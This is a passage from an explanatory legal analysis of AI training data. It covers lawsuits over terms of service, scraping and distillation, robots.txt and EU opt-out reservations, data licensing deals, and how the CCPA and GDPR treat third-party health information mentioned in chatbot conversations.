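Three later cases, also in federal courts in California, involve different legal claims. Otter.ai sells software that joins online meetings, records them and writes transcripts. Justin Brewer sued it in August 2025 after someone else on a Zoom call used the software. He alleges that Otter recorded him and trained on the conversation without his permission, in breach of federal and state wiretapping and computer-access laws. Otter's privacy policy makes account holders responsible for getting permission from the other people in a meeting. The court later combined Brewer's case with similar ones.

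Brewer had no Otter account, which may help him. Because he never accepted Otter's terms, Otter will find it hard to hold him to any arbitration clause or liability limit in them. California's wiretapping statute also allows $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, which makes it a much better basis for a claim than breach of contract.

Another user, Thomas Thele, sued Google under the same statute in November 2025. He alleges that in October Google switched on its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' consent, giving it access to their private communications. His case is mainly about access and recording. Google has said that it does not train its Gemini model on the content of people's Gmail.

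The case against Figma, which makes software for designing websites and apps, is the closest to a dispute over changed terms. In 2024 Figma announced that from 15 August it would train AI on the content of customers whose training setting was on. Like Atlassian, it set different defaults for different plans, with training on for the Starter and Professional plans and off for the more expensive Organization and Enterprise plans. In a class action filed in November 2025, customers allege that Figma enrolled them automatically after promising not to use their designs this way. Figma denies training without authorisation. If the case proceeds, much may depend on whether customers who didn't turn the setting off thereby authorised the training.

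At the start of 2026 all three cases were in their early stages, and no court had ruled on the merits.

### The FTC's warning about quiet changes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand a company's internal records before it files a case, so it is better placed than a user to find out what a company trained on. In February 2024, its staff warned companies that they might act unfairly or deceptively if they began using people's data for AI training and disclosed the change only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms or privacy policy.

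The warning, a blog post, restated a position the FTC had held for 20 years. In 2004 the agency settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' data, rented it out anyway, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC required it to get customers' consent before sharing data collected under the old policy, and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against the DNA-testing company 1Health, which had retroactively widened the range of companies it could share genetic data with.

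Since the warning, the FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against a company for quietly changing its terms to allow AI training. LinkedIn would have been an obvious candidate, since it introduced its training setting before it updated its privacy policy. The agency has also become less inclined to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on the AI writing service Rytr, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

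The warning may still have influenced how companies change their terms. Anthropic and GitHub both made their changes openly. A company that follows the FTC's advice can still make training the default, if it does so openly and only for data it collects afterwards.

### What made companies back down

Contract law did not reverse any of these changes. Meta published its terms in advance and gave customers a way to refuse, which is most of what a US court would require. The News/Media Alliance tried to use contract law by giving notice that its members "do not consent" to the terms. A publisher that sent such a notice but kept its Facebook page might have struggled to rely on the notice, since Meta's terms treated continued use as acceptance.

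Competition law let publishers object that they could not realistically leave, an objection that contract law mostly ignores. It is the clearest legal reason for Meta's retreat, though not the only one. Meta deleted "train" a day after the first news report, before any court or regulator had acted publicly. The CMA says the first postponement followed its "active engagement" with Meta. By the time Meta withdrew the terms, it faced two injunctions and a formal investigation. The timing suggests that publicity was enough to change the wording, but that courts and regulators were needed to stop the terms from taking effect. Publishers and politicians were also pressing Meta during those three weeks, however, so outsiders cannot be sure how much each influenced the company.

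Few publishers left Facebook. The Norwegian local paper Fjell-Ljom was the first in the Nordic countries to close its Facebook page, according to Journalisten's *Norsk domstol stoppar Metas nya villkor*. Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer have rivals, so their customers could more credibly threaten to leave. All three companies changed their terms within about two weeks without a court order.

Anthropic and GitHub also faced competition and criticism, but both went ahead with their changes. The changes did not apply to business customers, whose departure could have hurt the companies most.

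## Terms that forbid scraping or training on a model's outputs

Many website owners now have terms that forbid AI developers to scrape (automatically copy) their pages. To enforce such a ban in a US court, the owner must show that the company behind the scraper accepted the terms, that the terms forbid what it did, that federal copyright law does not displace the claim, and that a court can award a remedy worth suing for. Website owners have lost on each of these points, though rarely on all of them in one case.

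### Acceptance and breach

A court can sometimes treat knowledge of a site's terms as acceptance. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the web-services company Verio sent daily automated queries to a public database of domain names, and each answer came with conditions. The federal appeals court in New York held that Verio had accepted the conditions because it admitted knowing them and kept sending queries. A developer that keeps crawling a site after receiving a letter quoting the site's terms is in a similar position.

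Meta lost its contract claim against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It lost even though Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts and conceded that the sites' terms bound it while it had the accounts. Facebook's terms prohibited collecting data "using automated means (without our prior permission)". Bright Data scraped both sites and offered one dataset of 615 million Instagram records for $860,000.

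Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data because it had scraped only public pages, while logged out. The terms governed people's "use" of Facebook and Instagram, and he held that logged-out scraping was not "use". Meta pointed out that Bright Data had got past its CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Chen answered that a CAPTCHA only slows visitors down and doesn't restrict who may enter, as a password does, and that Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped anything behind a login. Meta dropped the rest of the case a month later and did not appeal.

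Meta could rewrite its terms to cover every visitor, with or without an account, but it would then have to prove that people who never signed up had agreed to them. A site can avoid relying on terms for logged-out visitors by putting its pages behind a login, as X (formerly Twitter) says it did with most of its content in July 2023, but it loses casual readers.

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco in June 2025 for scraping its users' posts to train Claude. Reddit's user agreement lets bots visit the site but not scrape it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Anthropic's lawyer accepted that reading at a hearing in March 2026. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. If Reddit proves this, Anthropic could hardly deny knowing that Reddit objected,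 but it could still deny having agreed to the contract, which its lawyer called "an allegation of a bargain".

### When copyright law displaces the contract

Congress wanted copyright law to be uniform across the country, so section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that duplicate it. Courts ask whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers, such as writing or photographs, and whether the plaintiff is asserting a right equivalent to a copyright owner's, such as the right to stop copying. A claim survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

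Every contract claim requires a promise, and courts disagree about whether that promise is enough to distinguish it from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago held that it was, because a contract binds only the people who made it while copyright binds everyone. The court enforced a licence that prohibited commercial use of a database of phone listings, although nobody could own copyright in the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York disagreed. Genius, a lyrics website, accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was equivalent to a copyright claim.

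In May 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed X's claims against Bright Data on the broader ground of conflict preemption, under which a state-law claim fails if it obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) distinguishes this doctrine from the express preemption in section 301 of the Copyright Act.

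Alsup (2024) restated his reasons that November in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. X does not own its users' posts, yet it claimed that its terms let it stop outsiders from copying them. This claim interfered with the users, who may be happy for others to copy their posts, and with the public's right of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. X's terms also restricted facts, such as who follows whom, that the Copyright Act lets anyone use.

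Alsup compared X to a historian who gathers other people's quotations and facts into a manuscript. If a second historian copies only the quotations and facts, the first has no claim over the copying, but may have one if the second got access to the manuscript unlawfully. Alsup therefore let X pursue its claims about access to its computers, but not those about the copying of posts, which matters more for AI training. In its access claims, X alleged that scrapers caused server failures, made up 99% of requests in some parts of the site, and forced it to spend over $100 million a year on extra capacity.

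*X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, praised conflict preemption as a smart way to avoid the many decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejecting preemption defences to contract claims. Those decisions are also a reason to doubt that the approach will last. Other district judges need not follow Alsup, and no appeals court appears to have reviewed his ruling. In April 2025 he let Bright Data pursue counterclaims in the same case alleging that X's terms create an illegal monopoly on public data and were partly meant to help Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025).

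Alsup had suggested that a claim protecting users' privacy might survive preemption. X tried to rely on that suggestion but failed, because its lawsuit did not seek to remedy any harm to privacy. Alsup thought X was willing to let others copy its users' posts "so long as it gets paid".

Reddit has a better privacy argument. It tells users they can delete their posts and says it requires paying licensees to delete them too. Anthropic never agreed to do that. But Reddit sells its users' posts, so Anthropic can use Alsup's point about payment against it. Reddit chose not to sue for copyright infringement, perhaps because its users own most of what it publishes. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said copyright claims would be "harder to prove".

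Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that Reddit's complaint was really about copying. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. She found that Reddit's claims rested on matters such as "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access" and "privacy covenants owed to users", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026).

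The law firm Crowell & Moring saw this as a sign that preemption may not shield AI companies from such claims (Crowell & Moring, *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026)). That reading may be too optimistic for websites, because a company that moves a case to federal court has to show that the case belongs there, and judges resolve any doubt against the company. Thompson also wrote that Reddit's agreement bound Anthropic, but she relied on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

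Anthropic then made its preemption argument in state court, asking Judge Harold Kahn to dismiss the case. The two sides argued for nearly two hours on 12 August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule. No decision appears to have been reported by early December, and no court has decided whether Anthropic broke the agreement.

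Reddit's state-law claims fared worse in New York, where it sued the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi. The dispute is over SerpApi scraping Reddit's content to sell to Perplexity, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The judge dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims as preempted but kept the claims about evading technical protections (Mealey's, *Judge*, 2026). The surviving claims rely on federal copyright law, so preemption is no defence to them.

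### What a website can recover

It can be hard to identify what a website lost through scraping, because it still has all its pages. X sued two nonprofits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech, and sought damages for the advertisers it lost after one of them published its findings. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2024. On appeal, one Ninth Circuit judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

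A website that sells access to its data is in a stronger position, because it can claim the fee the scraper avoided. Alsup found this theory plausible in X's case, since Bright Data's customers would otherwise have had to pay X. The theory helps Reddit, which sells access to its posts, much more than it helps a hobbyist forum that has never sold its data.

Since November 2024, X's terms have also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. A developer that took 100 million posts would owe $1.5 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing. A court could also refuse to enforce the amount if it was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it.

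An order to stop scraping can matter more to a website than money. The data company hiQ scraped LinkedIn profiles for years and won a ruling that this probably did not violate the federal computer-hacking statute. But in 2022 a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The parties settled on a judgment of $500,000, and hiQ agreed to stop scraping and destroy the data. hiQ had an account and had advertised on LinkedIn, so its acceptance of the agreement was much easier to prove than an ordinary crawler's would be.

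Copyright infringement can cost a developer far more than breach of contract. A US court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, without proof of loss. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors who accused it of pirating their books, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. That case was about how Anthropic got the books, and the judge had already held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims, which makes contracts attractive to websites even though the damages are smaller.

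### Robots.txt

Most websites ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt rather than suing, and the file can give each crawler different instructions. A site can exclude OpenAI's GPTBot with two lines, one naming the crawler and one disallowing every page. Google lets sites refuse AI training through a separate name, Google-Extended, without disappearing from its search results.

The engineer Martijn Koster proposed the robots.txt system in 1994, and crawlers followed it voluntarily. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a formal version in 2022 and noted that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

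Software can read robots.txt reliably, unlike terms of service, which are written for people. But the file does not require a crawler's owner to agree to anything, so a developer that ignores it has not broken a contract. The developer has not necessarily bypassed a technical barrier either. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented the publisher's robots.txt file, which he compared to a "keep off the grass" sign.

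The file can still be useful evidence. A developer that has read it can't easily claim it thought the site welcomed its crawler. A developer's public promise to obey such files may also support a claim that it misled the site. Reddit accuses Anthropic of saying it respected robots.txt while ignoring it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026).

Sites began using robots.txt against AI crawlers on a large scale in 2023, after OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supplied three large training datasets. By April 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text in one of them, C4, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Many sites had therefore prohibited crawling in their terms but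 not in robots.txt, where a crawler would look.

Blocking was much more common in later measurements, at least among news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 2025) reported that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9% of sites known for misinformation. These are percentages of sites rather than text, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for C4.

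Blocking a crawler in robots.txt does not guarantee that it stays away. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work, and its figures come from its own customers' sites. Many of those requests may also have come from chatbots looking up pages to answer a question, which developers do not always treat as crawling.

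### A reservation with legal force in Europe

In the EU, a website owner does not need a contract to forbid commercial training. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. This exception does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right in an appropriate manner. For online material, the reservation is made by "machine-readable means".

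A valid reservation makes the copying an infringement of copyright unless another exception applies, even if the developer never accepted the site's terms or visited the page that lists them. Only a rightsholder can make a reservation, so a forum whose users own their posts would need the right to act for them.

A reservation has no effect on the directive's separate exception for research organisations, in Article 3. Article 7 also makes contract terms unenforceable if they contradict the research exception, but it gives commercial miners no such protection. If a commercial developer had accepted a website's terms, the website could therefore sue it for breach of contract as well as infringement. European law has no general equivalent of US preemption. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive did not stop Ryanair from restricting the use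 of its flight data by contract, even if no copyright or database right protected the data.

German courts have considered what counts as machine-readable in a lawsuit by the photographer Robert Kneschke against LAION, a German nonprofit. LAION published a dataset of nearly six billion links to images with descriptions, which developers used to train image generators. In 2021 it downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website to check that the image matched its description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited using automated programs to access or download its content.

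The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, so it did not need to decide whether the agency's sentence was a valid reservation. It was inclined to think so. Modern AI can understand ordinary language, and the judges thought it would be inconsistent to let developers copy text to build such systems without expecting them to use the systems to read a reservation.

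Kneschke appealed, and in December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against him again. It held that the general mining exception also protected LAION, because the reservation was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. Kneschke had not shown that the technology available then could have detected the sentence and acted on it automatically. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

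The two courts disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because the appeal court judged the reservation by the technology of 2021. A language model in 2026 can easily read a sentence that prohibits scraping, so a developer that crawled the same page today would have a much weaker argument. Reading every site's terms would still be expensive for a crawler that visits billions of pages, and a court might have to decide how much of that expense the developer should bear. An owner would be safer putting the reservation in robots.txt as well as in the terms.

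The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations of rights, wherever the training takes place. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice also commit to following robots.txt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A robots.txt file can therefore protect a European publisher better than a contract that the crawler's owner has not accepted, even though the file has no contractual force.

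The UK's exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so commercial developers generally need permission to copy protected works there.

### Paying for permission

A developer can avoid these disputes by buying a licence. Reddit said in its 2024 stock-market filing that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. Reuters reported that Google's licence was worth about $60 million a year. News publishers have made similar agreements but seldom publish the price.

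| Seller | Buyer | Price | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google and others | $203 million in total over two to three years | Reddit's filing, 2024 |
| News Corp | OpenAI | Up to $250 million over five years, including credits | Press report, 2024 |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Press report, 2025 |
| Informa, an academic publisher | Microsoft | More than $10 million at first, then recurring payments | Company statement, 2024 |

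These prices cover more than permission to train. Google gets an organised, continuous feed of Reddit's posts, which is more reliable than crawling, and Amazon can show Times material in products such as Alexa. A developer might pay for these benefits even if it were confident that scraping was legal. The deals therefore do not prove that developers think they need permission, although they are presumably paying partly to avoid lawsuits.

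Small sites can't negotiate such deals individually. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, introduced a system that lets a site charge crawlers for each page and refuse those that don't pay. That September, a group of publishers and technology companies, including Reddit, launched Really Simple Licensing, which adds machine-readable licence terms to robots.txt. If a crawler's owner knows about a price in the file and takes the pages anyway, the site has a better argument that the owner accepted an offer. Courts have not yet ruled on that argument.

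In 2026, Meta tried to use its own terms to get permission to crawl business customers' websites, which would have given it some of the same rights without a licence fee.

### Developers' bans on competing models

When a developer enforces its own terms, there is seldom doubt that the user accepted them, because a company that sends a model millions of prompts normally needs an account and must accept the terms to get one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit using their services or outputs to develop competing models. Pandit and colleagues found restrictions on outputs in the contracts of all six services they studied.

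The restrictions vary. OpenAI's business terms have allowed customers to train models that classify or organise data, provided they do not distribute those models. A bank could use ChatGPT's answers to train a system that sorts its own email, but could not sell a rival chatbot built the same way. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model it released for others to run, barred people from using its outputs to improve other language models. Starting with Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama". The Chinese company DeepSeek expressly allows distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

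Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that bans on scraping or training on a model's outputs may be largely unenforceable. They first point out that US copyright protects only human authorship, so much of what a model writes belongs to nobody. Even where copyright exists, OpenAI assigns its rights in outputs to the user. A licence normally permits what the owner could otherwise prevent, so a developer that doesn't own the outputs may have nothing to license.

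The developer can still sue for breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley expect it to face the same preemption problem as X, because it would be using a standard contract to create something like copyright in material that copyright law leaves free. They think bans on competition are even more vulnerable than bans on harmful uses. They note that, when they wrote, developers had suspended accounts but none had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms. They would prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI are unacceptable.

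Developers can answer the ownership argument with *ProCD*. The seller of the phone listings did not own them either, but the court enforced its licence because the buyer had agreed to it. A developer can also present its ban as a condition of access to its computers, the kind of claim Alsup allowed X to pursue. Unlike a public web page, a chatbot's answer does not exist until the developer's computers produce it for a particular customer, so a court would probably accept that the developer has some right to decide whom it serves.

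These replies help a developer more in stopping a customer than in recovering money from it. A distiller that bought its answers through the API has already paid for them, so the developer cannot simply claim a lost fee. It would have to prove that it lost business to the new model and that the answers, rather than the rival's own engineering, caused the loss. California law, which governs OpenAI's standard US terms, is another obstacle because it disfavors contracts that stop people from engaging in a lawful business. Since 2020, its courts have judged restraints between companies by whether they harm competition more than they promote it.

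Privity, the rule that a contract generally binds only its parties, also limits the ban. Suppose a ChatGPT user posts 1,000 answers on a public forum and another company trains a model on them. The user owns whatever rights exist in the answers. Unless the company has its own account, it has made no promise to OpenAI, and OpenAI would have little basis for a contract claim against it.

Developers mostly enforce these terms by closing accounts, which they can do without going to court. This works against a customer that depends on the service, but it does little about a model the customer has already trained.

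### The accusation against six Chinese companies

The dispute over distillation has moved from contracts into foreign policy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms by using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

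Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal. But that defence does not address the complaint that the companies used someone else's model after agreeing not to.

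People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A developer suing for damages would have to prove how much distillation contributed, and most of the evidence is inside the Chinese companies.

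Even a developer that won a lawsuit in California might struggle to collect damages from a company whose assets are in China. The US government has other means of pressure, such as export controls, that do not require proof of a breach of contract. Its involvement suggests that the terms alone have not stopped the conduct they forbid.

### Whether developers forbid what they do themselves

Critics accuse developers of a double standard for training on websites whose owners objected, then objecting when others train on their models' outputs. Pandit and colleagues describe a similar imbalance between developers and consumers, in which the terms restrict how consumers use outputs while the developer uses both inputs and outputs for a wide range of its own purposes.

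The developers' best answer is that a distiller broke a promise, because it opened an account and accepted the ban. A developer that crawls public pages usually has not agreed to a ban, and if its copying was fair use, it needed no permission. A distiller also tends to build a direct substitute for the model it copies, whereas a chatbot trained on a gardening forum is a different kind of product from the forum.

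The answer is sound, but the distinction is less clear in practice. People may visit the gardening forum less if a chatbot answers their questions, and news publishers complain of losing readers in the same way. The argument about promises also depends on who can demand them. A developer can require an account before its model answers anything, but a public website that required one would lose many readers. The argument fails if a court finds that a developer who knew a site's terms thereby accepted them, as Reddit alleges of Anthropic.

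Anthropic's defence in that case could also undermine its own terms. It argues that copyright law displaces Reddit's contractual ban on copying posts. If it wins on broad grounds, a company accused of distilling Claude could cite the decision to argue that copyright law also displaces Anthropic's ban on training with Claude's answers. Anthropic could reply that Reddit's posts were on public pages and Claude's answers were not, so its own ban concerns access to a service. That difference is real, but it resembles the distinction Reddit is relying on against Anthropic.

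## How privacy statutes treat the same data

A contract about training data protects the people who signed it, while a privacy statute can protect anyone the data describes. This matters because people often write to chatbots about someone else. Suppose Daniel tells ChatGPT that his sister, Ruth Keller, has multiple sclerosis and has kept it from her employer, and asks how he can help. He has left on the setting that allows his chats to be used for training. Ruth has never used ChatGPT, and she learns about the conversation a month later.

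### Contract alone

Under OpenAI's terms, Daniel can delete the chat or turn off training for future ones. Ruth has no contract with OpenAI and can do neither. Only OpenAI could have a contractual claim over the mention of her illness, and it would be against Daniel for breaking his warranty about permissions.

Other US law adds little protection. In many states a person can sue someone who publicises private facts about them, but copying a chat into a training set doesn't publicise it. HIPAA, the health privacy statute, mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their suppliers. In a state without its own privacy statute, Ruth's best option would probably be to ask Daniel to delete the chat and hope that OpenAI had not yet trained on it.

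### Knowing and deleting in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies to larger companies that do business in the state, and it protects California residents even if they are not customers. A resident can ask OpenAI, for example, what personal information it has collected about them, where it came from and why OpenAI uses it.

Ruth's right to delete is narrower, since it covers only information that a company collected *from* the person making the request. OpenAI learned of her illness from Daniel, so he can ask OpenAI to delete that information and she apparently can't. The statute also lets a company refuse requests for specific information that it keeps on another person's behalf, which probably describes a chat stored in Daniel's account. That argument is harder to make for a copy in a training set. Ruth may therefore have a right to learn about that copy but not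 to delete it.

Californians can also tell a company not to sell their personal information. A sale means disclosing it to a third party for money or something else of value. OpenAI would be selling the chat if it traded the chat to another developer, but it discloses nothing to a third party when it trains its own model. Ruth could argue that a model discloses her illness if it repeats that information to strangers. California gave that argument some support in 2024, when it amended the CCPA to clarify that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. Even so, she would have to show that the model could reveal her illness and that someone had given OpenAI something of value in return.

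A separate right lets people limit a company's use of their sensitive information, including health information. It applies only if the company uses the information to infer characteristics about the person, and OpenAI could say that it trains on chats to improve its model, not to learn about Ruth.

The CCPA's general limit on purposes may help Ruth more. A company may use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it collected the information for, or to a compatible purpose. Under California's regulations, this depends on what the person the information describes would reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company, the source of the information and how clearly the company disclosed its plans. Ruth has no relationship with OpenAI and saw no disclosure, so she has a fair argument that training on her diagnosis exceeds this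 limit.

She can't take that argument to court, though, because the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. The California Privacy Protection Agency or the state's attorney general would have to act. Either can seek about $2,700 per violation, or about $8,000 if the violation was intentional.

### What California lets a supplier improve

If OpenAI got the same information from a business customer, such as a benefits adviser who used the firm's account to draft a letter for Ruth, OpenAI would be a service provider. California's regulations let a service provider use personal information internally to build or improve the services it provides to the business, even if the contract doesn't mention this use. The service provider may not use the information to perform services for someone else.

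The regulations give the example of an email marketing company that studies how people respond to one client's messages. The company can use what it learns to improve the service it offers everyone, but it can't use that client's mailing list to send another client's emails.

An AI supplier could argue that it is like the marketing company, because its model learns from one customer's letters how to write better letters for all customers. A regulator could reply that the model may also retain the letters' contents, and that the CCPA restricts a service provider from combining one customer's data with another's. No court appears to have settled this. OpenAI's contractual promise not to train on business customers' content is stricter than the regulation, at least on the supplier's reading.

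Venable warns that if a vendor trains a shared model on personal data from its customers, those customers may be "selling" the data under state privacy laws. The right to opt out of sale is most likely to affect training in this way. It would mainly constrain the benefits adviser, who would have to offer Ruth the opt-out.

### Why "necessary for the contract" is a weak ground

If Daniel and Ruth live in the EU, OpenAI needs a legal basis under the GDPR to train on the chat. Daniel does not need one, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but the exemption does not cover OpenAI.

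Three of the GDPR's six legal bases are plausible for commercial training: consent, necessity for a contract, and legitimate interests. Consent has to come from the person the data is about, so Daniel cannot consent on Ruth's behalf.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it difficult for a developer to rely on its contract with the user to justify processing personal data. The case was a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority over how Facebook combined data about its users. Meta argued that it needed the data to provide the personalised service promised in its terms. The court held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. It is not enough that the contract mentions the processing or that the company finds it useful.

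Training on Daniel's chat fails this test because ChatGPT can answer his question without it, as OpenAI shows by serving users who have opted out of training. The argument is even weaker for Ruth, because this legal basis applies only when the person whose data is used is a party to the contract.

### The legitimate-interests test

That leaves legitimate interests, which companies can rely on without asking anyone's permission. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how to apply this basis to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's regulator had requested the opinion because the national authorities had no common position. The opinion guides regulators and does not approve any particular company's training.

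A developer has to pass a test with three steps.

1. **A legitimate interest.** The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at present. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. **Necessity.** The developer must need the personal data and have no less intrusive way to achieve its purpose. If a model trained without personal data would do the job, the developer may not use personal data. The amount of data also has to be proportionate.
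3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest. Regulators look at how private the data is, how much of it there is, what could happen to people as a result and what they could reasonably expect.

OpenAI would probably pass the first step. On the second, it could argue that it needs real conversations to learn how people ask for help. That argument is persuasive for the chat as a whole, but not for Ruth's full name. The EDPB mentions substituting fake names and email addresses as a safeguard, and thinks it particularly suitable for training language models, where the actual details often don't matter. A model can learn to advise the relatives of someone with multiple sclerosis just as well from a chat in which Ruth's name has been changed to Anna Schmidt.

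The two siblings differ most clearly at the third step. The EDPB distinguishes first-party data, which a company collects from the person the data describes, from third-party data, which the company gets from somewhere else. Daniel's chat is first-party data about Daniel and third-party data about Ruth. Daniel has an account, received notice of the training and could have refused it, while Ruth's information reached OpenAI without her knowledge.

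The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people can reasonably expect their data to be used that way. It also notes that in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the EU Court of Justice did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights given the scale of Facebook's processing and its impact on users.

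A developer can improve its position with safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR requires. The EDPB's examples include an unconditional opt-out before training starts, a waiting period between collecting data and using it, and a way for people to report that a model has repeated their data. In Europe, an opt-out setting like ChatGPT's therefore strengthens the developer's argument that it has struck a fair balance. The setting helps Ruth less, since Daniel controls it.

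The UK kept most of the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, so the same three steps apply there.

### Objecting, and finding one sister among the chats

If a company processes someone's data on the basis of legitimate interests, that person can object for reasons relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling reasons that override the person's interests. Ruth has a good reason to object, since she could lose her job if her employer found out. If her objection succeeds, she can also ask OpenAI to erase the data, and it must normally answer within a month and free of charge.

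OpenAI would first have to find the information about Ruth, which could be hard because it organises chats by account and many women may share her name. The GDPR doesn't oblige a company to collect extra information just to identify someone, so Ruth would probably have to supply Daniel's account details, the date or a copy of the conversation. She therefore needs her brother's help to exercise any rights of her own.

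If OpenAI has already trained a model on the chat, Ruth's rights depend on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting or accidentally obtaining personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and the developer has to document this. A single mention of Ruth will probably leave no retrievable trace, in which case she can only get the stored chat erased.

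### Health data

The GDPR bans processing health data unless an exception applies, and a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The ban covers casual remarks. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer had published health data when she wrote on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. Information about Ruth's multiple sclerosis is clearly health data too.

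The two exceptions a developer might try are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Ruth has not consented, and she has been hiding the illness.

Datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary data are a much bigger problem for developers than a single chat. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the court held that if a company collects such data together and cannot separate it, the ban applies to the whole set when it contains "at least one sensitive data item" and no exception covers it. Taken literally, this would prohibit almost any large collection of consumer chats. The EDPB repeated the rule in its opinion but expressly left health data out of its analysis, so regulators have very little guidance on this question, although they have a detailed method for the easier one.

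### The Cologne ruling

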